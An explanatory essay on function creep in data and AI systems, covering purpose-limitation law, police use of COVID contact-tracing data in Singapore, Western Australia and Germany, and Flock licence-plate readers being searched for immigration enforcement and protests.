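# Function creep in deployed AI systems and how to detect it

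## What function creep is and why AI systems are prone to it

Function creep is the gradual change by which a system deployed for one purpose comes to serve others. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz describes an employer that installs a system to control which workers may enter the company's grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or to check whether people are wearing face masks and keeping their distance. This can happen without anyone having lied at the start, and the equipment at the gate may look the same. But the employer now uses the system to monitor workers, perhaps without anyone ever having asked them about it.

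### Koops's definition

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications use the term every year but that none had analysed the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

A system's "proper activity" is what it is for, as opposed to everything it could do. AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's course page *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which could crush a skull but whose function is still to hit nails. Identifying function creep therefore requires someone to have already settled what counts as proper, which is the most disputed part of the concept.

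"Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. A gate that checks twice as many workers as before hasn't undergone function creep, because its function is the same. "Imperceptibly" means that each step looks like a modest extension of the last, although together the steps produce a different sort of system. "Contestable" is weaker than "wrong". It means that people can reasonably dispute the change, because it happened without their noticing and they never had the chance to debate it first. Koops observes that the word "creep" also suggests stealth and uncanniness. People who use it are complaining about the change and asking for the debate that didn't happen.

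Function creep is presumably imperceptible to people who compare each step with the previous one. Someone who compares today's use with what people agreed to at deployment may see the change quite easily, if a record of the agreement exists. This is why so much of the practical work depends on a declared purpose, a written statement of what the system is for, against which someone can check its use.

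Koops also connects function creep with older ideas that help explain why a system's uses tend to expand rather than shrink. One is reverse adaptation, Langdon Winner's term in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* for people adjusting their ends to fit the means they already have. An employer with a record of every entry to the building will start to think of questions it could use the record to answer. Another is the ratchet effect, in which an extension is easy to make but hard to reverse because someone has come to rely on it.

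### Five routes, and some things that are not creep

A system can change in at least five ways relevant to function creep, and a monitor who watches for only one will miss the others.

The most familiar form of function creep is using a system for a new purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity scheme for AI agents in China, considers an authority that is given the power to trace who is behind an agent in cases of serious crime. Over time, the authority starts to use this power for administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring a legal order for each trace helps only while the law stays narrow. If the law widens, the tracing will too, and the paper accepts that no technical protocol can prevent this.

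A system can gain new users while its stated purpose hardly changes. Denmark's police DNA database still serves criminal investigation, but under the Prüm Treaty police forces across the EU can order searches in it. Function creep can also come from linking datasets. Kornweitz mentions law enforcement agencies that gain access to immigration service records and add publicly available data. The combination can reveal things that neither dataset held, even though each may be unchanged.

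A new technical capability, such as mask detection on the gate camera, is better treated as a warning of function creep than as creep itself, since it can go unused for years. It still makes sense to record when the capability appears, because from then on someone only has to decide to use it.

The last route is heavier consequences for the people affected. An attendance record that once settled payroll queries might now trigger dismissals, while the employer would still describe its purpose in the same words. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep does not explain this kind of change, because creep is an outward expansion, whereas a welfare system can shift from support towards control while keeping its overall role. The paper calls this drift and proposes to track it by comparing the system's profile at successive points in time.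 Whether or not drift deserves a separate name, it seems safer to check for it when looking for function creep, since people can lose benefits even when the system's stated purpose stays the same.

These changes also show up in different records. A new purpose may appear in the reasons users give for their searches, new users in the list of accounts, a data link in a sharing agreement, and a new capability in the vendor's release notes. More serious consequences may appear only in the files of whoever acts on the output, which could be another organisation.

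Function creep is a change in use that the organisation accepts, or at least tolerates. Individual misuse, such as a police officer looking up a former partner, breaks the organisation's rules, and the organisation would object if it knew. The line between the two can blur when many people break a rule and nobody enforces it, because the rule then has little force. Error is easier to distinguish from creep. A camera that mistakes one worker for another is still being used for its intended purpose, even though the result is wrong.

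Function creep is hardest to distinguish from openly agreed change. If a legislature or a works council debates a new use, understands what it involves and approves it, the system has a new purpose and this is not function creep. But approving one small extension doesn't mean approving the combined result of ten, and every step can be lawful without anyone having reviewed the whole. Legality is good evidence of open agreement, but not proof.

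### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Data-protection law has a rule aimed at roughly this problem, called purpose limitation. In the EU, it appears in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article, as reproduced by the Carter Center, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits later processing that is incompatible with them. It does not prohibit all new purposes, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how "incompatible" is interpreted.

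Article 6(4) sets out how to decide. The test applies where the new use rests neither on the person's consent nor on a law that meets certain conditions. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must then take into account, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned
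- the nature of the data, in particular whether they belong to specially protected categories or concern criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for those people
- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption

If the purposes are compatible, the controller can continue on its original legal basis. Otherwise it must find a new one, which may mean asking for consent, as *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains. According to the paper, the controller must assess compatibility case by case, with an understanding of what the people concerned expect.

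This test may not give a clear answer for the company gate. There is some link between letting workers in and recording when they arrived. Refusing is difficult for workers because the company employs them. Entry times are not very sensitive, though facial data can be if the system uses it to identify people. The consequences might include lost pay, and the safeguards could range from none to deletion within a day. An employer who wanted to find the new use compatible could probably do so, and a sceptical regulator could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

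Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) make a similar complaint in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. The organisation that wants the new use also applies the test, and they find the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". They add that the rule weakens when data are reused several times, because it requires compatibility with the original purpose rather than adherence to it. Function creep can then happen through a series of steps that are each defensible but together lead far from the original purpose.

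Legislators have decided that some purposes count as compatible without the test. The GDPR exempts archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. In the United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Article 8A, added in 2025, lists further cases, and a minister can extend the list with Parliament's approval. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus amendments would also affect the research exception. EDRi, a European digital rights network, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal's broad definition of scientific research could let commercial AI development rely on the exception. A compromise text from April, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), ties research to principles such as independence and public benefit, but confirms that research needs no additional compatibility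 test. The package was still a proposal in late October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not.

### Why the rule fits trained models badly

The deeper problem is that purpose limitation applies to personal data, and a trained model is commonly thought not to be personal data. In a hypothetical case from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and medical records to a research group at a university hospital. To improve diagnosis and treatment, the group trains a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. It then passes the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline and uses the predictions in its risk scores.

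The GDPR applies to the hospital's use of personal data at the start and to the insurer's conclusion about a particular applicant at the end. In between there is only a set of numerical weights. If the hospital used good anonymisation techniques during training, those weights are anonymous data, and the hospital can hand them over without limiting what they are used for. The insurer doesn't need the original recordings. The applicant has rights when the insurer applies the model, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get insurance. The patients made the model possible by volunteering, but they have no say over how it is used on strangers.

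In a variant of this case, the hospital shares the anonymised recordings and the insurer trains its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a real example of such data sharing, in which UK Biobank, a large medical research database, shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers. Their case about models rests instead on the structure of the law, which seems enough to establish that a gap exists, but not how often anyone uses it.

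Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff propose a purpose limitation for models, under which an organisation could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone training on an anonymised dataset would have to trace its origin and show that the new use follows the original purpose. In their recorded talk *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they still placed reusing models or data for other purposes outside both the GDPR and the EU AI Act, which ties many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose".

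The proposal suits the hospital's model well, but it is harder to see how it would work elsewhere. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, point out that companies rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models, so a strict reading would rule out much ordinary commercial machine learning. A large language model trained on text from millions of sources also has no single original purpose to keep to.

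### Why AI makes repurposing cheap

Software updates have made repurposing easier. To check workers for masks at the gate, an employer would once have had to post a guard there. Now a vendor can add that function to a networked camera through a software update, even if the camera was installed years ago and nobody considered this use when they bought it. *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (2013) raised a version of this concern about the Internet of Things, in which everyday objects exchange data without direct human involvement and people can control them remotely.

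Labour was the other large cost, because somebody had to watch the footage or read the files, and most organisations never had the staff. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of sustaining surveillance at scale once AI systems do the collecting and identifying. Some data were harmless mainly because nobody had time to look at them, and AI systems remove that limit.

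General-purpose models are the most prone to function creep because they can do many tasks and have no single built-in purpose. For example, a company might use a language model to summarise comments from staff surveys. A manager could then add one sentence to the prompt (the written instruction that the model receives), asking which respondents sound likely to resign or to organise a union. The company would then be using the survey for surveillance, without having bought or installed anything or changed the data it collects.

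Adding a function by editing a prompt saves money, but the loss of occasions to question the change may matter more. A budget request, a tender or an installer's visit each gave somebody a chance to ask what the new function was for. These steps were never designed as safeguards, and plenty of bad projects got past them, but they made changes visible. Editing a prompt provides no such chance unless someone deliberately arranges one.

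### If repurposing is normal, what is left of the concept?

Kornweitz goes further, arguing from the same flexibility that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. Kornweitz says the term is misleading because it implies that a system has a clear function from which it occasionally strays, whereas face recognition is built to be repurposed. In this view, the term also flatters the people in charge by suggesting that they control the system and that harmful uses are technical accidents, and it hides the question of who decided what the proper purpose was.

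Kornweitz discusses the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients. When the WFP announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would see them as suppliers of data to American agencies. The WFP said Palantir had no access to the recipients' data. The announcement put the workers in danger even though no function had changed.

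The case is a good argument against relying on technical monitoring alone, since no record of the system's activity would have shown anything. It is a weaker argument against the concept of function creep. The workers feared that the system might be put to a new use, and they could only fear a departure from the food programme's purpose because they had some idea of what that purpose was.

A different challenge comes from people who think reuse is often good. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) observes that reusing data in new contexts has contributed to progress in machine learning. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) collect stronger statements, including the view that big data reaches its potential only if organisations can repeatedly reuse data for different purposes. They do not think this makes purpose limitation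 obsolete. In their review of the technical evidence, they find that more data often brings diminishing returns and that many systems could manage with much less. But they grant that repurposing can have benefits, giving the example of using speech recordings from voice-operated devices to train algorithms that predict the speaker's health.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier fear insurers having very nearly this capability. The same inference from a voice can help a patient or raise a premium, so reuse alone can't make function creep objectionable. Whether it is objectionable depends more on who gets the result, what they do with it, and whether the people affected had any chance to object.

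Kornweitz also gives an example of welcome reuse. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that scored patients' health risks and found that it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Kornweitz describes this audit as a deliberate use of function creep. The term seems a poor fit, since the researchers published what they did and the algorithm's role in medicine did not change. Still, a rule against reuse strict enough to block such an audit would protect those responsible for the algorithm rather than the patients it scored.

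These objections show that creep is not always harmful and should not be treated as a rare malfunction, but a system's use can still move away from what people agreed to, and they may not notice in time to argue about it. If such movement is normal, that is a reason to check for it routinely instead of waiting for a scandal. Kornweitz's question about who sets the baseline still matters, because the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, usually writes the declared purpose and can make it so broad that nothing would count as a departure. Koops proposes that those responsible assess the system regularly and, where its function has changed, either argue why the change fits what the system is for or take steps to make it more acceptable. People outside the organisation can then respond to that argument or those steps.

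## Contact-tracing data and criminal investigations

Singapore launched TraceTogether, one of the first national contact-tracing apps, on 20 March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each phone kept an encrypted record of the others it had been near. When a user tested positive for COVID-19, the Ministry of Health could ask for this record, decrypt it and contact the people in it. The government later gave out a wearable token that did the same job without a phone.

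The declared purpose of the data was unusually clear. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Launch Of New App For Contact Tracing* (2020), the records would leave a phone only when its owner sent them to the authorities "to facilitate contact tracing". Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, repeated this to Parliament on 5 June, saying "This data is only used for contact tracing", according to the official record, *TraceTogether Programme* (2020).

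### A promise that was untrue from the first day

Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets a police officer ranked sergeant or above order anyone to hand over documents, objects or data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. Refusing is an offence. The Ministry of Law's (2010) text of the Code already lists section 20 as a power to order production. Subsection (5) lets the police use the power "despite any provision in any other law" on access to the material. According to the annotations in LawPlayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 20*, a copy of the current statute, that subsection comes from a 2018 Act.

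From the day TraceTogether launched, the police could demand its records, regardless of its privacy statement. Keeping the records on people's own devices didn't prevent this. Balakrishnan (2021) later explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that officers could require anyone involved in or assisting an investigation to produce their phone or token.

The police tried once to get contact-tracing data, for a murder that occurred in May 2020. They obtained nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app, according to *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), a speech by Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs. Tan gave the date of the murder but not of the request, so it is unclear whether the police had already asked for the data when Balakrishnan gave his assurance in June.

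The correction took months, and Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, reported Balakrishnan's account of the delay. In late October 2020, a member of the public asked him whether he was certain that the police couldn't use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the Code applied and that the police had already made one request. Ministers then discussed whether to exempt the data. In early December, a member of Parliament filed a question on the same point. Tan (2021) answered on 4 January 2021, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" for criminal investigations.

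Until that day, the app's privacy statement said that data shared with the ministry would be used "solely" for contact tracing. The opposition politician Gerald Giam saved copies from 12.25 that afternoon and from after the change, and described both in *TraceTogether and police investigations* (Giam, 2021). Balakrishnan told Parliament on 5 January that he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise. This may well explain what he said in June, but not why the privacy statement stayed up after October.

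The delay mattered because the government was urging people to join. In November it had made the next stage of reopening conditional on 70% of the population signing up, a target reportedly reached on 21 December. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (Singh, 2021), Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that some Singaporeans suspected officials of withholding the information until then, while others thought the government had just been careless. The published timeline doesn't show which group was right, but people who joined in those weeks were relying on a statement that at least one minister knew to be wrong.

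Whether this was function creep is debatable, because the system's use hardly changed: the police made one fruitless request. Monitoring its use would have revealed very little, but anyone who compared the promise with the Code could have found the problem before the first download.

### What the February 2021 law changed

The government admitted its error on 8 January and promised legislation, which Parliament passed on 2 February. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies may use contact-tracing data that identifies individuals only for contact tracing, except that the police may use it to investigate and prosecute serious offences. There are seven categories of these:

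- unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody where there is reason to fear imminent harm to others
- kidnapping, abduction and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

The limits override any other written law, which removes the problem section 20 had created. They also cover data collected before the law existed. A person may refuse an order that breaches the limits, and an official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Ministers can't add categories by order; only Parliament can.

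Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) described the law as allowing the government to use the data in certain criminal investigations. That is right relative to the original promise, but the law reduced the powers police had under the Code, which had let them demand the data for any offence under investigation. The Workers' Party, Singh's party, supported the bill for this reason, although Singh would have preferred to keep the data for contact tracing alone. The smaller Progress Singapore Party voted against it. Fan's *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (2021) quotes party member Leong Mun Wai urging the government to "keep to its original promise".

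### The case for police access and the reply

The government argued that it would be unreasonable to deny the police any class of data when lives were at stake. Balakrishnan pointed out that the police can obtain phone and bank records, which are also sensitive. Tan asked members to imagine that a terrorist attack had just happened and that contact records could identify the other attackers before they struck again. Balakrishnan gave the example of a kidnapped child whose parents find the token and beg the police to unlock it.

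Critics mostly didn't deny that such cases were possible. Singh replied that the police already had cameras, phone forensics and witnesses, and that making their work more convenient might not justify weakening trust during a pandemic. The Workers' Party (2021) added in another speech that the records would be incomplete, since people switch off Bluetooth and leave tokens at home. If solving one serious crime justified access, Giam asked, what about one cluster of infections that went undetected because a few people had disabled the app?

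Later evidence somewhat supports the critics. In April 2022 the home affairs minister confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) that the police had not used the data in investigations since that first request. The exception was evidently not vital to everyday policing, since nobody used it for over a year. But the government had justified it as necessary for rare emergencies, and a short period without one doesn't refute that argument. The stronger objection is that the government could have made the same argument in March 2020, when people could still have considered it when deciding whether to join.

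### Whether the disclosure reduced uptake

Participation rose from 78% in early January 2021 to above 80% by 1 February, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Balakrishnan said that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people had asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 had joined.

These figures are weak evidence about trust, because they count everyone who downloaded the app or collected a token, whether or not they went on to use it. Singh mentioned anecdotal reports of people who used the app to enter a building and then turned off Bluetooth, and asked whether the government could count them. He also cited a survey by the Institute of Policy Studies in which only 49% of respondents accepted having their phone data tracked without consent, but the institute had published it in May 2020,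 long before the disclosure. A useful study would have measured active use among the same people before and after 4 January. The disclosure doesn't seem to have stopped people from signing up, but without such a study, its effect on trust is unknown.

### Western Australia's check-in data

Much of what happened in Singapore also happened in Western Australia, with a different kind of system. SafeWA, launched on 25 November 2020, recorded visits to venues. Users scanned a code at the door, and the app sent their name, phone number, location and time of entry to a central database. The state government promised to use the records only for COVID-19 contact tracing and "not … for any other purpose". From 5 December, people entering certain venues had to register, through the app or otherwise.

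A week later someone shot dead Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, at a Perth racetrack. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) reports that the police obtained an order to produce a business record under the Criminal Investigation Act 2006 on 14 December, and received data on 1,639 check-ins at the venue on 23 December. By late May 2021 they had sought SafeWA data seven times and obtained it three times. Their requests also concerned a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that had left someone with a cut lip. Singapore's government always defended access by citing the most serious crimes, but Western Australia had no law limiting access to such crimes, and police there sought the data for a minor assault within six months.

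The legal basis was less certain than in Singapore. Morris and Bunn doubt that a health department's check-in records count as "business records", although the State Solicitor advised that the police could obtain them on that basis. As State Emergency Coordinator, Christopher Dawson signed the directions that made registration compulsory. He was also the Commissioner of Police, and his officers sought the data less than two weeks later.

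The police access came to light when the state's Auditor General, who was auditing the app, asked who had used its data. The health department disclosed the police orders in March 2021, as ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* recounts. The government knew by April but told the public only in mid-June, a delay criticised in the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021). During that time, it asked the police to stop. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that they declined, so the government rushed through an Act restricting the data to contact tracing and a few other specified purposes, excluding general criminal investigation.

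### COVIDSafe and Luca

Australia's federal government had dealt with this problem a year earlier. Its app, COVIDSafe, used the same Bluetooth protocol as TraceTogether. Australia was the only other country to have adopted the protocol at the time of the Singapore disclosure, according to Engadget's *Singapore police can access data from the country's contract tracing app*. But a ministerial order at the app's launch in April 2020 and an Act in May together made it a crime to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing, and overrode other laws. The protection didn't extend to the check-in systems that the states built later, so SafeWA had none.

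A legal ban doesn't stop every kind of access. In November 2020, Australia's intelligence watchdog reported that agencies had picked up COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully collecting other material. The watchdog found no evidence that they had decrypted or used the data.

German authorities used data from the check-in app Luca in a police investigation, although the law already reserved such data for contact tracing. Luca was privately developed, and its records could be read only if both the venue and the local health office released them. After a man had a fatal fall while leaving a pub in Mainz in November 2021, police looking for witnesses turned to the health office, which simulated an infection at the pub so that the venue would release its guest data. Investigators then contacted 21 guests. The broadcaster SWR reported this in January 2022, and prosecutors conceded that there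 had been no sufficient legal basis. Luca's encryption required both parties to cooperate, but it couldn't verify the reason given for releasing the data.

### Leaving less to repurpose

Another way to protect contact records is to avoid giving the authorities a readable copy. In the system that Apple and Google offered to health authorities in 2020, phones broadcast random codes that change every few minutes. A person who tests positive can publish the keys that generated their codes. Other phones download these keys, check them against the codes they have received and warn their owners of a match. No central server records who met whom, so the police have no central list of contacts to demand.

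TraceTogether was a hybrid system whose records also began on the phone, but after an upload the health ministry could turn the codes into phone numbers. The Apple–Google design therefore protects users less by keeping records on the phone than by leaving no one able to link a code to a name. TraceTogether also became more revealing over time. At launch, users registered only a phone number, but by June 2020 the app also recorded national identity numbers. There were then plans to combine it with SafeEntry, Singapore's check-in system. TraceTogether held data on who had met whom, and SafeEntry held data on where people had been. In September, more than three months before the disclosure, researchers at Singapore Management University warned in CAIDG's *Strengthening measures for safe reopening of activities* (2020) that combining the two would let the state establish both.

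Because of its stronger protection, the Apple–Google design gives health authorities no list of contacts to call and much less information for tracing a cluster to its source. They also can't check whether a wall stood between two people whose phones registered as close. Singapore's government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half, although that figure doesn't isolate the app's contribution. Singapore's choice also had a technical drawback, since iPhones suspended the app's Bluetooth scanning whenever it ran in the background.

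### The earliest record that would have revealed the gap

When an organisation promises that data will serve only one purpose, a reviewer can ask who will hold the data, which laws can compel each holder to produce it, and whether any law exempts the data from those powers. In Singapore, a reviewer could have answered these questions on 20 March 2020. The launch announcement promised a single use, but section 20 allowed another and no exemption existed. The public found out more than nine months later. A reviewer should also save a dated copy of the promise. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Factsheet* (2020) on TraceTogether still bears its June 2020 date, but the ministry updated it on 6 January 2021, according to a note that doesn't give the earlier wording.

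Comparing the promise of 25 November 2020 with the Criminal Investigation Act would have raised the question of whether police could obtain SafeWA data, but the doubt about "business records" might have left it unresolved. The order of 14 December settled the question, and both the police and the health department had the order three months before the auditor asked.

For COVIDSafe, the same comparison would have shown that the law already barred police from the data, and the first public sign of a remaining gap was the intelligence watchdog's report. The law would have looked sound for Luca too. The earliest record that could have revealed the problem with Luca was probably the health office's request to the pub, which referred to an infection when there was no patient. Anyone checking such requests against confirmed cases could have noticed this.

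## How licence-plate readers came to serve other purposes

Licence-plate readers are camera systems that record passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. American towns buy them mostly to find stolen cars, wanted suspects and missing people. In 2025, journalists and researchers found that police had also used the largest such network to help with deportations, to look into protests and to find a woman who had had an abortion. In Singapore and Western Australia, police had sought data that a health authority collected for another purpose, whereas police had the plate-reader data from the start. The change was in what officers searched for, on whose behalf and through whose cameras.

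### How a networked plate reader works

The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, founded in 2017. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes its system. A solar-powered camera by the road photographs every car that passes. Software records the plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack or a broken window as text, which Flock stores in a central database with the time and place. For 30 days, under the usual settings, police can search by full or partial plate, or by description, to see where cameras recorded a vehicle, and they rarely get a warrant first.

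The system can also alert police without anyone running a search, by comparing each plate with hot lists of vehicles they are looking for. On its public page, the Sparks Police Department in Nevada reports that its 45 cameras detected 403,596 vehicles in 30 days and produced 4,148 hot-list alerts. Most of the stored records must therefore concern drivers nobody was looking for.

Each customer can keep its camera network private or share it with named agencies, its whole state or the whole country. The technology news site 404 Media explained in *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* that an agency can search other states' cameras only if it shares its own. A small town therefore has a strong reason to opt in, since sharing a few cameras gives it access to tens of thousands. Shops and neighbourhood associations can also share their cameras with the police.

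Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Volunteers counting independently for the mapping site DeFlock had located around 110,000 by August 2026, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*

Flock offers each customer two monthly audit reports. One lists searches by the customer's own staff. The other, the Network Audit, lists searches of the customer's cameras by outside users. It gives each user's agency, the time, the plate, the number of networks searched and the reason the user entered. Neither report includes results, so they don't show how many searches led to an arrest.

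### Immigration searches by local police

*ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025), published by 404 Media in May 2025, describes a Network Audit from the police in Danville, Illinois. Anonymous researchers had obtained the audit through a public records request. It covered June 2024 to early May 2025 and listed millions of searches by agencies around the country. The researchers filtered these for terms such as "immigration" and "ICE" (US Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and found more than 4,000 matches.

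ICE had no contract with Flock. Local officers with accounts ran the searches, sometimes as an informal favour to a federal agent. A Dallas police search for "ICE+ERO", the ICE branch that handles deportations, covered 77,771 devices in 6,674 networks.

The figure of 4,000 is only a rough guide to how often police used the system for immigration enforcement. Many entries named Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency that also investigates trafficking and other crimes. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said one of their searches concerned a nationwide retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said a search it had labelled "immigration" arose from a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. But the filter would have missed any immigration search with a vaguer label.

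Some entries mentioning ICE date from the Biden administration, but every entry listing "immigration" as the reason came after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Federal policy had changed, and police could help enforce the new policy with the cameras and accounts they already had.

Illinois bans the use of plate-reader data for immigration enforcement. Danville's police chief denied that his department was doing such searches, and the mayor said that "what is being alleged is not happening". The chief may well have been right about his officers, but the log recorded other agencies searching Danville's cameras. Some of those agencies were in places that had openly chosen to help ICE. A search could therefore follow local policy in the officer's jurisdiction and still be function creep in Danville.

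It was also foreseeable, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California had described ICE's use of a rival company's plate database in 2019 (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*).

### How Border Patrol reached Washington's cameras

Washington State restricts the help local agencies can give with civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested records from 48 police agencies there and found three ways federal agencies had accessed local licence-plate data.

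At least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with US Border Patrol. In other cases, local officers searched on a federal agency's behalf. A user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, for example, entered "ICE" as the reason for two searches of 89 networks on 23 May 2025. Out-of-state police ran thousands more immigration-related searches that reached Washington's cameras.

The third route was harder to explain. Border Patrol's own searches appeared in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised them. One was Renton, near Seattle, whose deputy chief said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that his department had not clicked a box to give federal agencies access. Flock Safety said in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it never shares customers' data without their knowledge or permission.

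Both could have been honest if departments had switched on national searching without realising that it included federal agencies. UWCHR considered this possibility but could not confirm it, because the records didn't include the relevant setting. A department also couldn't have relied on its list of sharing partners to know who could search its cameras. Renton's list contained no federal or out-of-state agencies, yet Border Patrol had searched its cameras. Renton's own officers could search up to 6,511 networks, although only 91 were listed as shared with them.

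Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) dates a trial with Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, from 9 May to 24 August 2025, the same dates as the first and last searches UWCHR found. In *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (2026), Marlow and Stanley write for the ACLU that Flock had told the police chief in Loveland, Colorado, that federal agencies no longer had access to the town's readers. The company later admitted to the trials and said it had "communicated poorly".

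In August 2025, Flock ended such trials and removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches. This addressed direct access, but local officers could still run searches on ICE's behalf. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes searches by Florida's fish and wildlife commission that reached more than 5,000 networks in January 2026. One stated reason was "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", which looks like a standard category rather than an officer's own note. If so, immigration enforcement had become an ordinary use of the system. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments were assisting ICE by August. That assistance could include sharing Flock data.

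### The immigration hot list

Police can also use the cameras for immigration enforcement without running a search. Many agencies check passing plates against hot lists from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. Each agency chooses its topics from a menu in Flock's settings, which includes stolen vehicles, missing people and "Immigration Violator". Maass (2026) explained in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that only ICE can add "Immigration Violator" records, and that some of them rest on warrants that ICE agents issue without a judge's review. Maass works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

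If the topic is switched on, local police get an alert when a listed vehicle passes. Flock told EFF that ICE doesn't receive the alert, although the local agency may pass it on. Sparks had the topic switched on while its public page listed immigration enforcement among the prohibited uses. That page named the FBI database as a source of hot lists but didn't list the topics selected from it.

It isn't clear how many agencies chose the topic deliberately. Maass describes a menu from which agencies select topics, while Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data* describes an option to opt out of immigration alerts. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's records requests when Maass wrote, too few to estimate how common the setting is. Anyone checking for this use would need to look at the settings rather than the search logs, because an automatic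 alert involves no search and no typed reason.

### Searches linked to protests

EFF also obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, and that 19 of them did so around the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest-related searches. In Tempe, Arizona, police gave a No Kings protest as the reason for three searches, apparently for any red vehicle on the road within a certain period.

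EFF acknowledges that some of these searches probably concerned real crimes, and notes that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip about someone planning to harm protesters. In most cases, though, the officer named no offence, and often gave only "protest" as the reason. Some searches also focused on particular groups. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens in one day for a "DXE Operation", a reference to the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere. The group said the searches coincided with an annual gathering that usually ends in a protest.

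Flock Safety replied in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) that 19 agencies out of 3,900 is about 0.48%, and that this suggests isolated incidents rather than mass surveillance. But 19 is the count for the No Kings protests alone. EFF's figure of more than 50 agencies gives about 1.3%. Flock is right that this is still a small minority, and the share of all searches is far smaller.

However, EFF could count only searches that mentioned protests or related terms. About 20% of the reasons it reviewed, or roughly 2.4 million out of 12 million, were vague words such as "investigation" or "query". Nobody outside the agency can determine the purpose of those searches. Most may be routine, but the number of protest searches could be well above the hundreds that EFF identified.

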